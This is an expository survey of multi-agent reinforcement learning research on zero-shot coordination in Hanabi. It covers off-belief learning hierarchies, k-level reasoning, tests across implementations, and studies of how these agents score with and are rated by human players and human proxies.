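The belief network's task is also difficult because it learns from random games, which usually end quickly with three failed plays, but the program then applies it to games in which a trained policy scores 20 points or more. Late in such a game, the histories it receives are unlike anything in its training data.

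Cui and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse to measure it, by reducing the number of lives to two and removing the check that rejects impossible hands. The belief network then produced a valid hand on only about 83% of turns, and level-1 agents scored 16.71 in cross-play. When they also trained the network on situations that π₁ reaches, while still making it predict hands as if past play had been random, it produced valid hands more than 99.5% of the time and the score rose to 21.15. The problem is small in standard Hanabi, with three lives and the check in place. Level 1 scored 21.50 in their rerun, and their best improved version scored 21.61.

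### Why literal beliefs are not enough as an input

Hu and colleagues point out that computing the literal probabilities and feeding them to an ordinary self-play learner doesn't prevent conventions. The SAD agents already received such probabilities and still failed when paired with agents from other training runs.

Adding an input doesn't stop the network from using the others. Ben's network might receive a 30% probability that his newest card is playable, but it also receives Ana's last action. After a blue hint, playing that card earns a point 96% of the time. Because training adjusts the network to predict what the play actually earns, the 30% becomes one weak clue among several.

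Hiding Ana's actions wouldn't solve the problem either. Her hint would still change the literal probabilities by making one of Ben's cards certain to be blue. A network could learn to play the newest card whenever an older card has just become known to be blue, which would be the same code in a different form.

OBL takes the opposite approach. Ben's network can see every action Ana takes, but in the imaginary games her choice of action is almost unrelated to his cards, apart from the content of her hints. Because the code doesn't help predict the outcomes the network learns from, training doesn't teach the network to use it.

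### How level 1 plays Hanabi

Level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points in two-player self-play and 20.85 when paired with agents from other training runs. The 0.07-point difference is what one would expect if separate runs learn nearly the same policy. The difference for the Other-Play agents in the same paper was more than 2 points.

Literal play can also lower scores. Those Other-Play agents did better than the level-1 agents on both tests, even though they agreed less with one another. With Clone Bot, the human proxy, the level-1 agents did better, scoring 13.56 against 8.55 for Other-Play, although they had never seen a human game.

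The disadvantage comes from needing precise information. In more than 60% of their plays, the level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of the card. When Fukushima and colleagues replayed 1,000 games by a level-1 agent, the two players together made about 23 plays per game. If the same share holds in those games, the players fully identified about 14 cards per game before playing them, with at most 29 hints available. A hint can point to several cards at once, but hint tokens still run short, and players who share a code can get a card played with one hint.

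A player doesn't always need to know both the colour and rank of a card to play it safely. At the start of a game, for example, any 1 is playable. Suppose Ben's card in the opening example is a green 1. The hint "green" leaves him with a 3/10 chance that the card is playable and little reason to risk it. The hint "1" makes him certain, so an Ana trained with OBL should name the rank.

The records fit this preference. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, sorted a level-1 agent's plays by what had happened to the card beforehand:

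| Situation | Share of level-1 plays |
|---|---|
| The partner has just pointed to the card with a rank hint | 36.9% |
| The partner has just pointed to it with a colour hint | 18.1% |
| The partner pointed to it earlier | 40.6% |
| No hint has ever pointed to it | 4.3% |

The plays in the last row are gambles or deductions from other evidence, such as hints that excluded the card. A gamble can make sense, because the team loses a life but no points for each of its first two failed plays. But these plays failed 10 to 14 percentage points more often than literal information predicts. Over all plays, failures were only about 1.6 points less frequent than predicted.

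A likely explanation is that the agents ignore the absence of hints. Level-1 players tend to point out cards their partner can play, so a card that has received no hint for several turns is less likely to be playable than a card chosen at random. A person would probably notice this, but a level-1 agent calculates as though its partner had been naming colours and ranks at random, so it infers very little from the lack of a hint.

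The 7-point drop when level-1 agents play with Clone Bot instead of other level-1 agents probably has a similar cause. People choose hints for reasons, and a level-1 agent misses what it could infer from those reasons. People also look for reasons in the hints they receive, and can infer something the giver didn't intend. When language models played a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues found that the player receiving a hint often assumed the giver was following the "good touch principle", a human convention that hints should point only to cards the team will eventually play, when the giver wasn't. A level-1 agent has no reason to follow this convention either, so a partner who relies on it may play a card that the hint was only meant to describe.

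### What the agent takes into account about its partner

Level 1 treats its partner differently when giving information than when receiving it. Ana's training accounts for how Ben responds to her hints, because his reply contributes to her learning target. She therefore learns to tell him things he doesn't know and can use. Her network doesn't need to represent his beliefs to do this. It may only have learned which hints work in which situations.

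When Ben receives the hint, he updates on its content and doesn't ask why Ana gave it. He therefore can't take part in a finesse, which requires a player to work out the reason for a hint that seems strange. He also learns nothing from her discards except which cards they were. Cui and colleagues conclude that a level-1 agent has no incentive to communicate private information through its behaviour. Hints are still worthwhile, because under the rules of the game the partner receives their content however they interpret the choice to give them.

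Ben's picture of Ana is therefore deliberately false. She doesn't play at random, and an observer could tell after watching a few of her games. Meta AI's account describes the random policy as common knowledge that each player can assume about the others, even though they may actually play very differently. Level-1 agents cooperate because they all make the same false assumption and plan for partners who make it too. An accurate model of a partner would let them score more, but only with that partner.

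A level-1 agent keeps this assumption however long the game goes on. If a human partner always named red when they wanted the newest card played, the agent would still ignore the pattern the tenth time. Hayler and colleagues count it as a limitation that OBL discards conventions players form during the interaction, along with the arbitrary ones from training. They prefer this excessive caution to relying on a code the partner doesn't share, and they describe avoiding both errors as an open problem.

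## What happens when agents reason about how earlier levels would act?

A level-1 agent treats its partner's past moves as random, so it ignores the reasons behind a hint. To account for those reasons, Hu and colleagues repeat off-belief learning, using each level's policy as the base policy for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone has played like a level-1 agent so far and will play like a level-2 agent from now on. It therefore interprets its partner's earlier moves as attempts to score points or share useful facts. If its partner passed up a move that looked good, it infers that the partner probably saw a reason against it.

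The training procedure barely changes. The belief network now learns from games between level-1 agents, so it samples hands that the player would probably hold if a level-1 agent had taken the partner's actions. Hu and colleagues also start each level's networks from those of the level below, which saves time.

### One hint at three levels

Suppose the red stack stands at 3, the other stacks are lower, and the players have discarded every spare red 1, 2 and 3. Two red 4s and the red 5 are left, and Ben sees none of them in Ana's hand. Ana tells Ben that exactly one of his cards is red.

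If Ana acted at random, she would be as likely to hint red for the 5 as for a 4. A level-1 Ben therefore gives the card a 2/3 chance of being playable and may wait for a second hint.

A level-1 Ana doesn't choose at random. Hu and colleagues found that their level-1 agents sometimes name a card's colour first and sometimes its rank, depending on which hint gives the partner the better literal chance of having a playable card. Here the rank would be a poor start. If Ben sees no 4s, only two of the ten he might hold are red, so the hint "4" would leave him with a 20% chance. Ana names red first when she wants a red 4 played, and she has less reason to hint at the 5 yet. Say she names red in 50% of situations where the card is a 4 and in 5% where it is the 5. A level-2 Ben then calculates

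0.5 × 2/3 / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3) = 0.95

He plays the card after one hint, which saves a token.

A level-2 Ana expects Ben to play the card if she names red. If she named red for the 5, he would probably misplay it, and the team would lose a life and the only red 5. Suppose she makes that mistake in only 0.5% of such situations. A level-3 Ben, who interprets her hint as a level-2 agent's, puts the chance that the card is playable at 99.5%, so naming red in this position has come to mean "play this card". Hu and colleagues describe the same process in their trained agents, whose conventions begin with level 1's order of hints and become stronger and more nuanced at each level.

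The same reasoning can give a colour hint the opposite meaning. On the first turn, a level-1 Ana who wants Ben to play a green 1 should name the rank. If she is ten times less likely to name green for a 1 than for another green card, a level-2 Ben who gets a green hint should lower his estimate of the chance that his card is playable from 30% to 4%. The same hint would mean the card is playable if it came from a partner who names colours only for playable cards. To interpret the hint, Ben needs to know what Ana thinks he will do with it as well as that she is helpful.

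### How the scores change

Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each level and tested every pairing over 5,000 two-player games:

| Level | Itself | Other runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot (human proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

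Scores rise most between level 1 and level 2 on every measure. By level 4, the agents come within 0.04 points of Other-Play's self-play score and beat its cross-play score by 2 points. They also score about twice as much as Other-Play with Clone Bot and five times as much with Color Bot.

The score with Rank Bot falls after level 2, from 15.99 to 14.46. This drop is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, although the change from level 2 to level 3 could be noise. One clue comes from *Off-Team Learning*, in which Cui and colleagues counted the games that new level-4 agents and Rank Bot lost by running out of lives. The level-4 agents caused only 23% of these losses. Rank Bot caused the rest, probably because it often took a rank hint as an instruction to play when the other agent meant something else. With Clone Bot, the level-4 agents caused 11% of such losses.

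Level 4's score of 16.76 is still well below the 21.01 that Clone Bot averages with itself. The higher levels do become more like Clone Bot in that they play fewer cards when they know both the colour and rank, and they use colour and rank about equally, as people do. But Hu and colleagues point out that people also discard as predictably as possible for their partners, which off-belief learning doesn't capture.

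In three-player games, teams drawn from three different training runs averaged 20.41, 22.50, 22.85 and 23.02 at levels 1 to 4, against 17.36 for Other-Play. When paired with Clone Bot, agents at the four levels scored 13.10, 14.09, 13.96 and 13.88. All four scores beat Other-Play's 12.18, but the standard errors are almost half a point, so it is unclear which level is best with Clone Bot.

### Other ways to build a hierarchy

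Behavioural economists had already used hierarchies like this to describe how people play games. In *k-level reasoning*, a level-*k* player chooses the best response to a level-(*k* − 1) player. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, the player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Experiments suggest that people usually reason only a few levels deep, and less deeply when they expect an inexperienced partner.

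Off-belief learning differs in how it treats the future:

| Method | A level-*k* player attributes past actions to | And expects future actions from |
|---|---|---|
| k-level reasoning | Level *k* − 1 | Level *k* − 1 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | A mixture of lower levels | The same mixture |
| Off-belief learning | Level *k* − 1 | Level *k* |

In the cat-and-dog game, a level-1 Ana in either of the older hierarchies expects Ben to move at random, so she bails out for 1 point. With k-level reasoning, a level-2 Ana should remove the barrier, because a level-1 Ben guesses correctly when he can see the animal. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 Ana also has to allow for a Ben who moves at random. If she thinks the two kinds of Ben are equally likely, removing the barrier earns only about 0.08 points on average, so she bails out too. The cognitive-hierarchy agents that Hu and colleagues trained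 never learned to remove the barrier. They bailed out at level 1 and later switched to using the light as a code, which earned +10 with some partners and −10 with others.

Linguists and psychologists use a related model called the *rational speech acts* framework. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and adds a second listener who reasons about that speaker. Suppose Ana wants Ben to identify one card, which both know is a red 4, a red 5 or a blue 5, all equally likely. She says "red". A literal listener gives the two red cards 50% each. But for the red 4 she could have said "4", which fits only one card, while for the red 5 she could only say "red" or "5", which each fit two. If she chooses each word in proportion to how likely it is to make a literal listener pick the right card, she says "red" a third of the time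 for the red 4 and half the time for the red 5. The second listener therefore gives the red 5 a probability of 60%.

Level 2 of off-belief learning makes the same kind of inference, but the speaker is an agent trained to play a game. On each turn, the agent must choose between hinting, playing and discarding, and a hint is worth only the points it leads to. Hu and colleagues note that researchers have mostly applied the rational speech acts framework to simple communication tasks, whereas off-belief learning can train a similar hierarchy for a game as large as Hanabi.

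### Training all the levels at once

K-level reasoning at first worked badly in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the order of training in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). The usual approach is to train one level for 24 hours, freeze it and train the next level to play with it. Because each level learned the quirks of the frozen agent below it, level-5 agents trained this way scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent from their own run but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs.

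With their own level-4 partners, these agents ran out of lives in 0.4% of games. With level-4 agents from other runs, the average was about 19.8%, a rough figure because results varied widely between runs. In more than 90% of the games lost this way, the agent estimated that the play that ended the game would gain points and that any safe alternative would lose points. These estimates make no sense, and Cui and colleagues take them as a sign that the agent was in situations unlike any it had trained on.

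They solved this by training all five levels at the same time, for 24 hours in total. Every 50 training steps, each level sends its current network to a central server and collects the latest version of the level below. Every level plays almost at random early in training and becomes more consistent over time. Level *k* therefore learns alongside many versions of its partner, most of which are less consistent than the final one. It meets a wider range of situations and can infer less from its partner's choices, so it has to depend more on the literal content of hints.

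Cui and colleagues checked this explanation with belief networks. They trained one network on the games of a finished level-1 agent, and another on the games of a mixture of ten versions saved during that agent's training. The prediction error for hidden cards was 1.58 for the finished agent and 1.70 for the mixture, so the mixture's actions did reveal less about those cards.

They also trained an agent as a *best response* to the whole hierarchy, at the same time as the other levels. About 37% of its partners came from level 5, 37% from level 4, 18% from level 3 and the rest from lower levels. They would use this agent to play with strangers. They suggest that it can adapt to a new partner during a game because it has had to play well with several kinds of partner.

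| Method | Other runs | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-level, one level at a time | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| k-level, all at once | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| The same, with best response | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all at once | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |

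Cui and colleagues' claim to the best result yet with a human proxy depends on which score for off-belief learning one uses. They report 16.00 for level 4 with Clone Bot, while Hu and colleagues report 16.76, which is higher than the best response's 16.59. The first row's scores with Color Bot and Rank Bot are also reversed between the two papers, so one of them must have mislabelled columns. The best response's scores with those two bots are close enough that a similar mistake would hardly matter.

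K-level reasoning is also easier to apply, because the program never has to place an imaginary hand in a copy of the game. The cognitive hierarchy probably did worse because even its level-5 agent trained mostly with partners from levels 1 and 2. Those partners' hints are less reliable, and the agent has less reason to give hints to them.

The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same principle, "respond to the level below", but their cross-play scores differ by 5 points. Treutlein and colleagues proposed letting developers share high-level ideas but not code. Developers who shared only the idea of k-level reasoning, without specifying when to train each level, could have ended up with either result.

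### Does everyone get the same hierarchy?

In theory, the outcome of off-belief learning depends much less on chance. At a given temperature above zero, each base policy leads to exactly one next policy, so every training run that starts from random play should arrive at the same level 2 policy, the same level 3 policy and so on.

In practice, Hu and colleagues' agents began to differ between runs at higher levels even in the cat-and-dog game. They explain that some situations occur so rarely that the estimates for them are noisy, and that each new level amplifies the noise. At a temperature of 1, a level-1 Ana switches on the light in fewer than 1% of games, equally often for cats and dogs. In 1,000 games, that is about eight times. Suppose that by chance six of the eight animals are cats:

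1. The belief network learns that the light means a 75% chance of a cat.
2. For a level-2 Ben, guessing "cat" is now worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points, while bailing out is worth 0.5. He guesses "cat".
3. A level-2 Ana who sees a cat can now earn 10 points with the light, compared with 5 for removing the barrier. She switches on the light.
4. At level 3, the light really has been a signal for "cat" in the games the belief network learns from.

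In another run, six of the eight animals might be dogs, and the light would come to mean the opposite. With exact beliefs, the light would remain uninformative at every level. Hu and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature would help, because players would use the light more often and the estimates would be less noisy.

Hanabi shows a milder form of this drift. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.17, 0.25 and 0.34 at levels 2, 3 and 4. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Off-Team Learning* and added a fifth level. Cross-play scores peaked at 24.10 at level 3, then fell to 24.03 at level 4 and 23.99 at level 5. That decline is within the margin of error, but the gap between self-play and cross-play also widened, from 0.41% of the self-play score at level 3 to 1.28% at level 5.

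They attribute this partly to the training data. As at level 1, each belief network has to interpret games played by a better policy than the one it learned from, and each policy trains only with copies of itself. When they also trained each level on games with the levels just above and below it, and trained the belief networks on similarly varied games, the cross-play score rose to 24.30 at level 5 and the gap shrank to 0.16%. In the harder version with two lives, training the belief network on the next level's games cut the gap at level 3 from 3.27% to 0.46%. Most of the drift therefore seems to come from approximation errors that better training can reduce.

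Even with exact training, developers would have to agree on some settings, including the temperature and how many levels to train. If players move simultaneously, the developers must also agree on an artificial order of play, because changing the order can change the resulting policy, as Hu and colleagues note. The choice of base policy matters less, since any starting policy that ignores private information leads to essentially the same level 1.

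### Same method, different code

Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination by running one program several times with different random seeds. Real strangers would write separate programs and fill in details that the published method leaves open. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues asked whether this difference matters.

They tested one method, Other-Play, in the Yokai Learning Environment, a recent alternative to Hanabi that two of them had helped create. The agents learned with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard algorithm that directly adjusts each player's action probabilities.

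The researchers first compared three network designs, two with memory (called GRU and LSTM) and one without. They trained each with a weaker and a stronger reward for keeping the agent's choices varied, a setting known as the entropy coefficient. The networks with memory did much better, and so did the stronger reward. They then made further versions by changing details that another programmer might have chosen differently:

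- the number of hidden layers and the way the network's initial weights are set
- whether the learning rate stays constant or falls during training
- whether to limit the size of updates to the network and to its value estimates
- the number of batches that the training data is split into
- how much to discount later points, and a parameter called λ-GAE used in estimating how much better an action was than expected

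This gave 22 implementations. The researchers trained each one with eight seeds, producing 176 policies, and a single run could take up to nine hours on a graphics processor. They discarded 11 implementations that averaged fewer than 5 points in self-play, reasoning that little can be learned about coordination from incompetent agents.

| Pairing | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
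| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.889 | 4.611 to 5.168 |
| Different implementations | 4.849 | 4.755 to 4.943 |

The difference is 0.04 points, well within the margin of error. Wolski and colleagues conclude that testing across seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing across implementations. The intervals are wide enough that different code could still lower the score by about a third of a point.

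The researchers also found that a few bad seeds can distort the usual way of averaging. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. If every seed played every other, these three would take part in a disproportionate share of the pairings. The researchers therefore used each seed only once per pair of implementations when calculating confidence intervals.

The earlier paper *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that, in standard training, strongly rewarding varied choices and then always taking the most probable action at test time can greatly change the cross-play score between seeds. This need not contradict Wolski and colleagues' result, because they measured only whether differences in settings make agents worse partners for each other. A setting can affect how well agents coordinate in general without having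 that effect.

Their evidence also covers only some of the ways that strangers' programs might differ. One team produced all 22 implementations by changing settings in the same basic algorithm, so the tests did not include programs whose writers had misread the method or used a different algorithm. The researchers say the question remains open for other games, for algorithms such as Q-learning, and for off-belief learning, which uses Q-learning in Hanabi and also needs a separate belief network at each level.

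In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues used off-belief learning to train some level-4 agents partly on 3,200 recorded games by Rank Bot or Clone Bot. These agents scored 23.67 and 23.64 with ordinary level-4 agents, which average 23.66 with one another. The change in training data did no visible harm, but this is limited evidence because both kinds of agent used belief networks trained on ordinary level-3 play and differed only at the last level.

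### Reasoning about a partner, or fixing a code?

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups off-belief learning with Other-Play as methods that try to recover coordination by suppressing arbitrary conventions. This describes level 1 well, but conventions return at later levels. One could say that the agents derive these conventions by reasoning about what a helpful partner would do, or that the procedure settles on one code out of many, which the agents understand because they all went through the same procedure.

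High cross-play scores are consistent with both descriptions. In Treutlein and colleagues' tie-breaking method, a random network determines the code, and agents that share the network still coordinate well. A better test is to pair the agents with partners that learned differently, since a randomly chosen code shouldn't help them coordinate with those partners.

From level 1 to level 2, scores rose by 5.2 points with Rank Bot, 5.5 with Color Bot and 2.5 with Clone Bot. None of these partners learned from the hierarchy, and they use different hints to mean "play". Hu and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that most partners, whatever their conventions, tend to make good moves and share useful facts, so assuming this improves an agent's beliefs about its hand. Level 2 may also score higher partly because it is a more efficient player in general. These gains are still the best evidence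 that the hierarchy captures something about partners beyond its own private conventions.

Levels 3 and 4 fit that description less well. Between levels 2 and 4, scores rose by 3.0 points with Color Bot and 0.7 with Clone Bot, but fell by 1.5 with Rank Bot. Better understanding of partners alone would not explain the drop. The hierarchy seems to have been settling into particular conventions that happen to suit a partner who names colours. When two hints would serve a literal reader almost equally well, a small difference can decide which one level 1 prefers, and each later level builds on that preference.

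The reasoning about partners takes place during training, when a level-2 agent's network learns responses that suit a level-1 partner. During the game, the agent applies those responses with any partner, without simulating a level-1 agent when it receives a hint. Even when it plays with a copy of itself, its assumption about its partner is slightly wrong, because it attributes the copy's past moves to level 1. Hu and colleagues prove that if the levels stop changing, the resulting policy is close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Each agent's assumption about its partner would then be correct, as long as the partner came from the same hierarchy.

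## How well do these agents cooperate with people?

People learn Hanabi from friends, rulebooks and online communities, so an agent's scores with them show whether its conventions work with partners who didn't learn through its training method. Researchers have run few such tests because live games take a lot of time to organise, and much of the evidence comes from games with programs that imitate people.

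### Other-Play and self-play with human partners

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The researchers told them nothing about how either agent played or had learned, and varied which agent came first. Because some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

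| Agent | Mean score with people | Standard error | Games lost on lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.75 | 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 1.18 | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two. If the two agents were equally good, the Other-Play agent would win at least 15 of the 18 untied decks only about 0.4% of the time.

These are partial scores, which count the cards on the stacks even after a third failed play. Under strict scoring, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75 points, because only 15% of its games would have scored anything. The Other-Play agent could have averaged at most 13.75.

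This gap was hard to predict from the agents' scores with other agents. In cross-play, the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 and the Other-Play agent's group had averaged 22.07, a difference of about one point, compared with 6.6 points with people. Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people, but the self-play agent's results show that it isn't sufficient.

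Other-Play's 15.75 was also close to the roughly 15.0 that a simpler, hand-written agent had averaged. Markus Eger and colleagues designed that agent for human partners. The players and decks differed, so these scores don't show which agent is better.

### Similar scores, different opinions

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues studied both how many points people score with a learned agent and whether they like playing with it. They paired 29 adults with an Other-Play agent supplied by its developers and with SmartBot, the hand-written program that assumes its partner is another SmartBot. Each person played three games with one agent and then three with the other, without knowing which was which, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. The players rated the agents on seven-point scales after each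 game and compared them directly at the end.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71). This is weak evidence that the agents were equally good, because individual results varied enormously. For ten of the 29 participants, the three-game totals with the two agents differed by at least 17 points, and six of those ten did better with Other-Play. The researchers also let the decks vary freely, which added noise. (They say that the 2020 test used only two decks, but Hu and colleagues report comparisons on 20.)

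Participants' opinions were much less divided. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also rated it more reliable and better at Hanabi. Mental effort was the only measure that showed no clear difference between the agents.

Siu and colleagues divided the participants into 19 experts and 10 novices based on how they rated their own experience. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, but the experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding.

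Even people who did very well with Other-Play disliked it. Three participants scored 24 with it, one of them twice:

| Participant | Three-game total with Other-Play | Three-game total with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

All three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Some comments suggest why. After the Other-Play agent failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Others found the agent easy to play with only because they had given up cooperating with it. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps less with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners trained to play with strangers, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards.

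A team can also score well when only one partner understands the other's hints. An agent that interprets a person's hints correctly can play its own cards correctly even if the person can't understand the agent's hints. The study doesn't measure each partner's understanding separately, so it can't confirm this explanation.

Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second. Siu and colleagues attribute this to people adapting their play as they gained experience. In the 2020 test, each person played only one game with each agent, which left little time to adapt.

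### How cooperative a partner seems

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, used Hanabi games played by 94 students to test two questionnaires, both with ratings from 1 to 6. Students used the *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* to rate the partner, for example on whether it made its aims clear. They used the *Teaming Perception Scale* to rate whether the players felt like a team and how much the student and the partner each contributed.

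Each student played two games with another person, two with Piers (a hand-written agent whose rules come from human play), and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers.

| Mean rating | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| – the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| – the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
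| – the student's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Students rated Piers almost as highly as a human partner. The difference in perceived cooperativity was small, and the difference in overall teaming perception wasn't statistically significant. Rainbow scored far lower on both scales. Its overall teaming score understates how poorly it did as a partner, because a third of the questions ask about the student's own contribution, which students rated about equally with every partner.

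After playing but before giving their ratings, the students learned whether their partner was a person or a program. This may have affected the comparison between people and programs, but it doesn't readily explain the gap between the two programs.

Attig and colleagues' study doesn't show that people find learned agents uncooperative in general. They needed partners of clearly different quality to test whether their questionnaires could detect the difference, and they expected Rainbow to do badly because agents that train with a single partner tend to play poorly with others. They recommend that later studies compare the ratings with objective measures such as task performance and error rates.

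None of these three studies tested off-belief learning with people. Its results with human-like play come from programs that stand in for people, including Clone Bot and a newer group of proxies.

### Building a stand-in for a person

Earlier researchers built their own human proxies and didn't release them, which made results hard to compare. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a shared test in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2). They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of strategies, but they combine and adapt these strategies, so they don't all play alike.

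The researchers trained two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games, in two stages:

1. A recurrent network learned to predict each person's next action from what that player had seen so far. This is *behavioural cloning*, and the result is a *clone*. The researchers shuffled the colours during training.
2. The clone then improved by playing with copies of itself, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

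In the second stage, training minimises

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × *D*

The self-play loss is lower when the proxy chooses actions that lead to higher scores. *D* measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's:

*D* = Σ clone(*a*) × ln[clone(*a*) / proxy(*a*)]

The sum runs over all actions *a*. If the clone names red with probability 0.9 and discards with probability 0.1, *D* is zero when the proxy does the same, 0.37 when it names red half the time, and 1.76 when it names red only a tenth of the time. The weight λ was 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 or 0.15 for the three-player ones.

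The clones needed this second stage because they often failed when a game reached an unfamiliar situation. When they played with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones did so in 76% and 66%. None of the finished proxies scored zero in more than 0.34% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97, close to the 23.09 average in the human records.

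Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

- **Predicting actions.** In two-player games kept out of training, each proxy's most probable action matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. The person's action was among the proxy's top two choices 82% of the time.
- **Style of play.** Players in the two-player records knew on average 44% of the two facts, colour and rank, about each card they played. The proxies knew 43% and 44%. (For level-1 off-belief agents, the figure would be above 60%.) The proxies also gave hints about as often as people.
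- **Playing with clones.** One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. A version trained without the penalty averaged only 6.93 with the same two proxies.

The researchers also annotated games by the proxies and found that they mostly followed H-Group conventions, with some lapses that looked human.

All of these checks compare the proxies with recorded games or with programs trained on those games. None tests the proxies in direct play with people, which Dizdarević and colleagues describe as the ultimate validation.

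The researchers released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, to encourage methods that need little human data. They kept the other games and the proxies private so that nobody could train an agent specifically to suit them. An entering team must register its experiment in advance, and then gets one run of 1,000 games with the proxies through an online interface. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts human actions in unseen games.

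### How the agents scored

Dizdarević and colleagues tested several existing methods. In *best response to a clone*, an agent learns to score well with a fixed clone as its partner. It starts with self-play and gradually switches to playing with the clone. In *fictitious co-play*, an agent learns to play with many self-play agents, including versions saved earlier in their training. The researchers used four saved versions of each of 36 self-play agents, for a total of 144 training partners. They also prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, to choose moves.

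The scores below are strict, so a game lost on lives counts as zero.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Median | Three players: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
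| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Human proxies with each other* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

The clones in this table learned only from the released games. AH2AC2 has a public leaderboard for later entries, so the ranking may have changed since 2025.

Off-belief learning came within 1.7 points of the proxies' own average without using any human games. With Clone Bot, the gap had been more than 4 points. The new proxies' extra training probably explains part of the improvement, because it made them less likely to collapse in unfamiliar situations. An agent's score with a human proxy can therefore depend heavily on how researchers built the proxy.

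Other-Play's median of 19 is much higher than its mean of 13.91, which suggests that it usually played fairly well but sometimes failed completely. If its successful games averaged 20 points, it must have scored zero in about 30% of its games.

Imitating people more accurately did not make an agent better at cooperating with them. In unseen two-player games, clones trained on the released games chose the same action as the person 46% of the time, but the clone in the challenge scored only 2.12 with the proxies. Agents trained to respond to a clone matched people's actions only 25% of the time, yet the one in the challenge scored 19.41 because it had learned which actions work well with a human-like partner.

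More human data helped. A best-response agent trained with a clone that had learned from the full private collection scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, gains of about 3 and 7 points. But the clone and the proxies had learned from the same games, so this was a weak test of how well the agent plays with unfamiliar partners.

Adding a description of the H-Group conventions to DeepSeek-R1's prompt raised its two-player score by 4.5 points but hardly changed its three-player score. The researchers ran only 100 games for each version, and newer language models may do better.

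The table compares particular agents, and some represent their methods better than others. The off-belief agent came from the original project. Dizdarević and colleagues trained fictitious co-play and self-play only once each, and their Other-Play agent had no memory, unlike the one people played with in the live tests.

### Four ways to prepare for a human partner

Other-Play and off-belief learning use no human data, and neither requires the agent to estimate how a particular person plays. Off-belief learning still scores highly, which suggests that many of the inferences a level-4 agent makes about a level-3 partner also hold for skilled human players.

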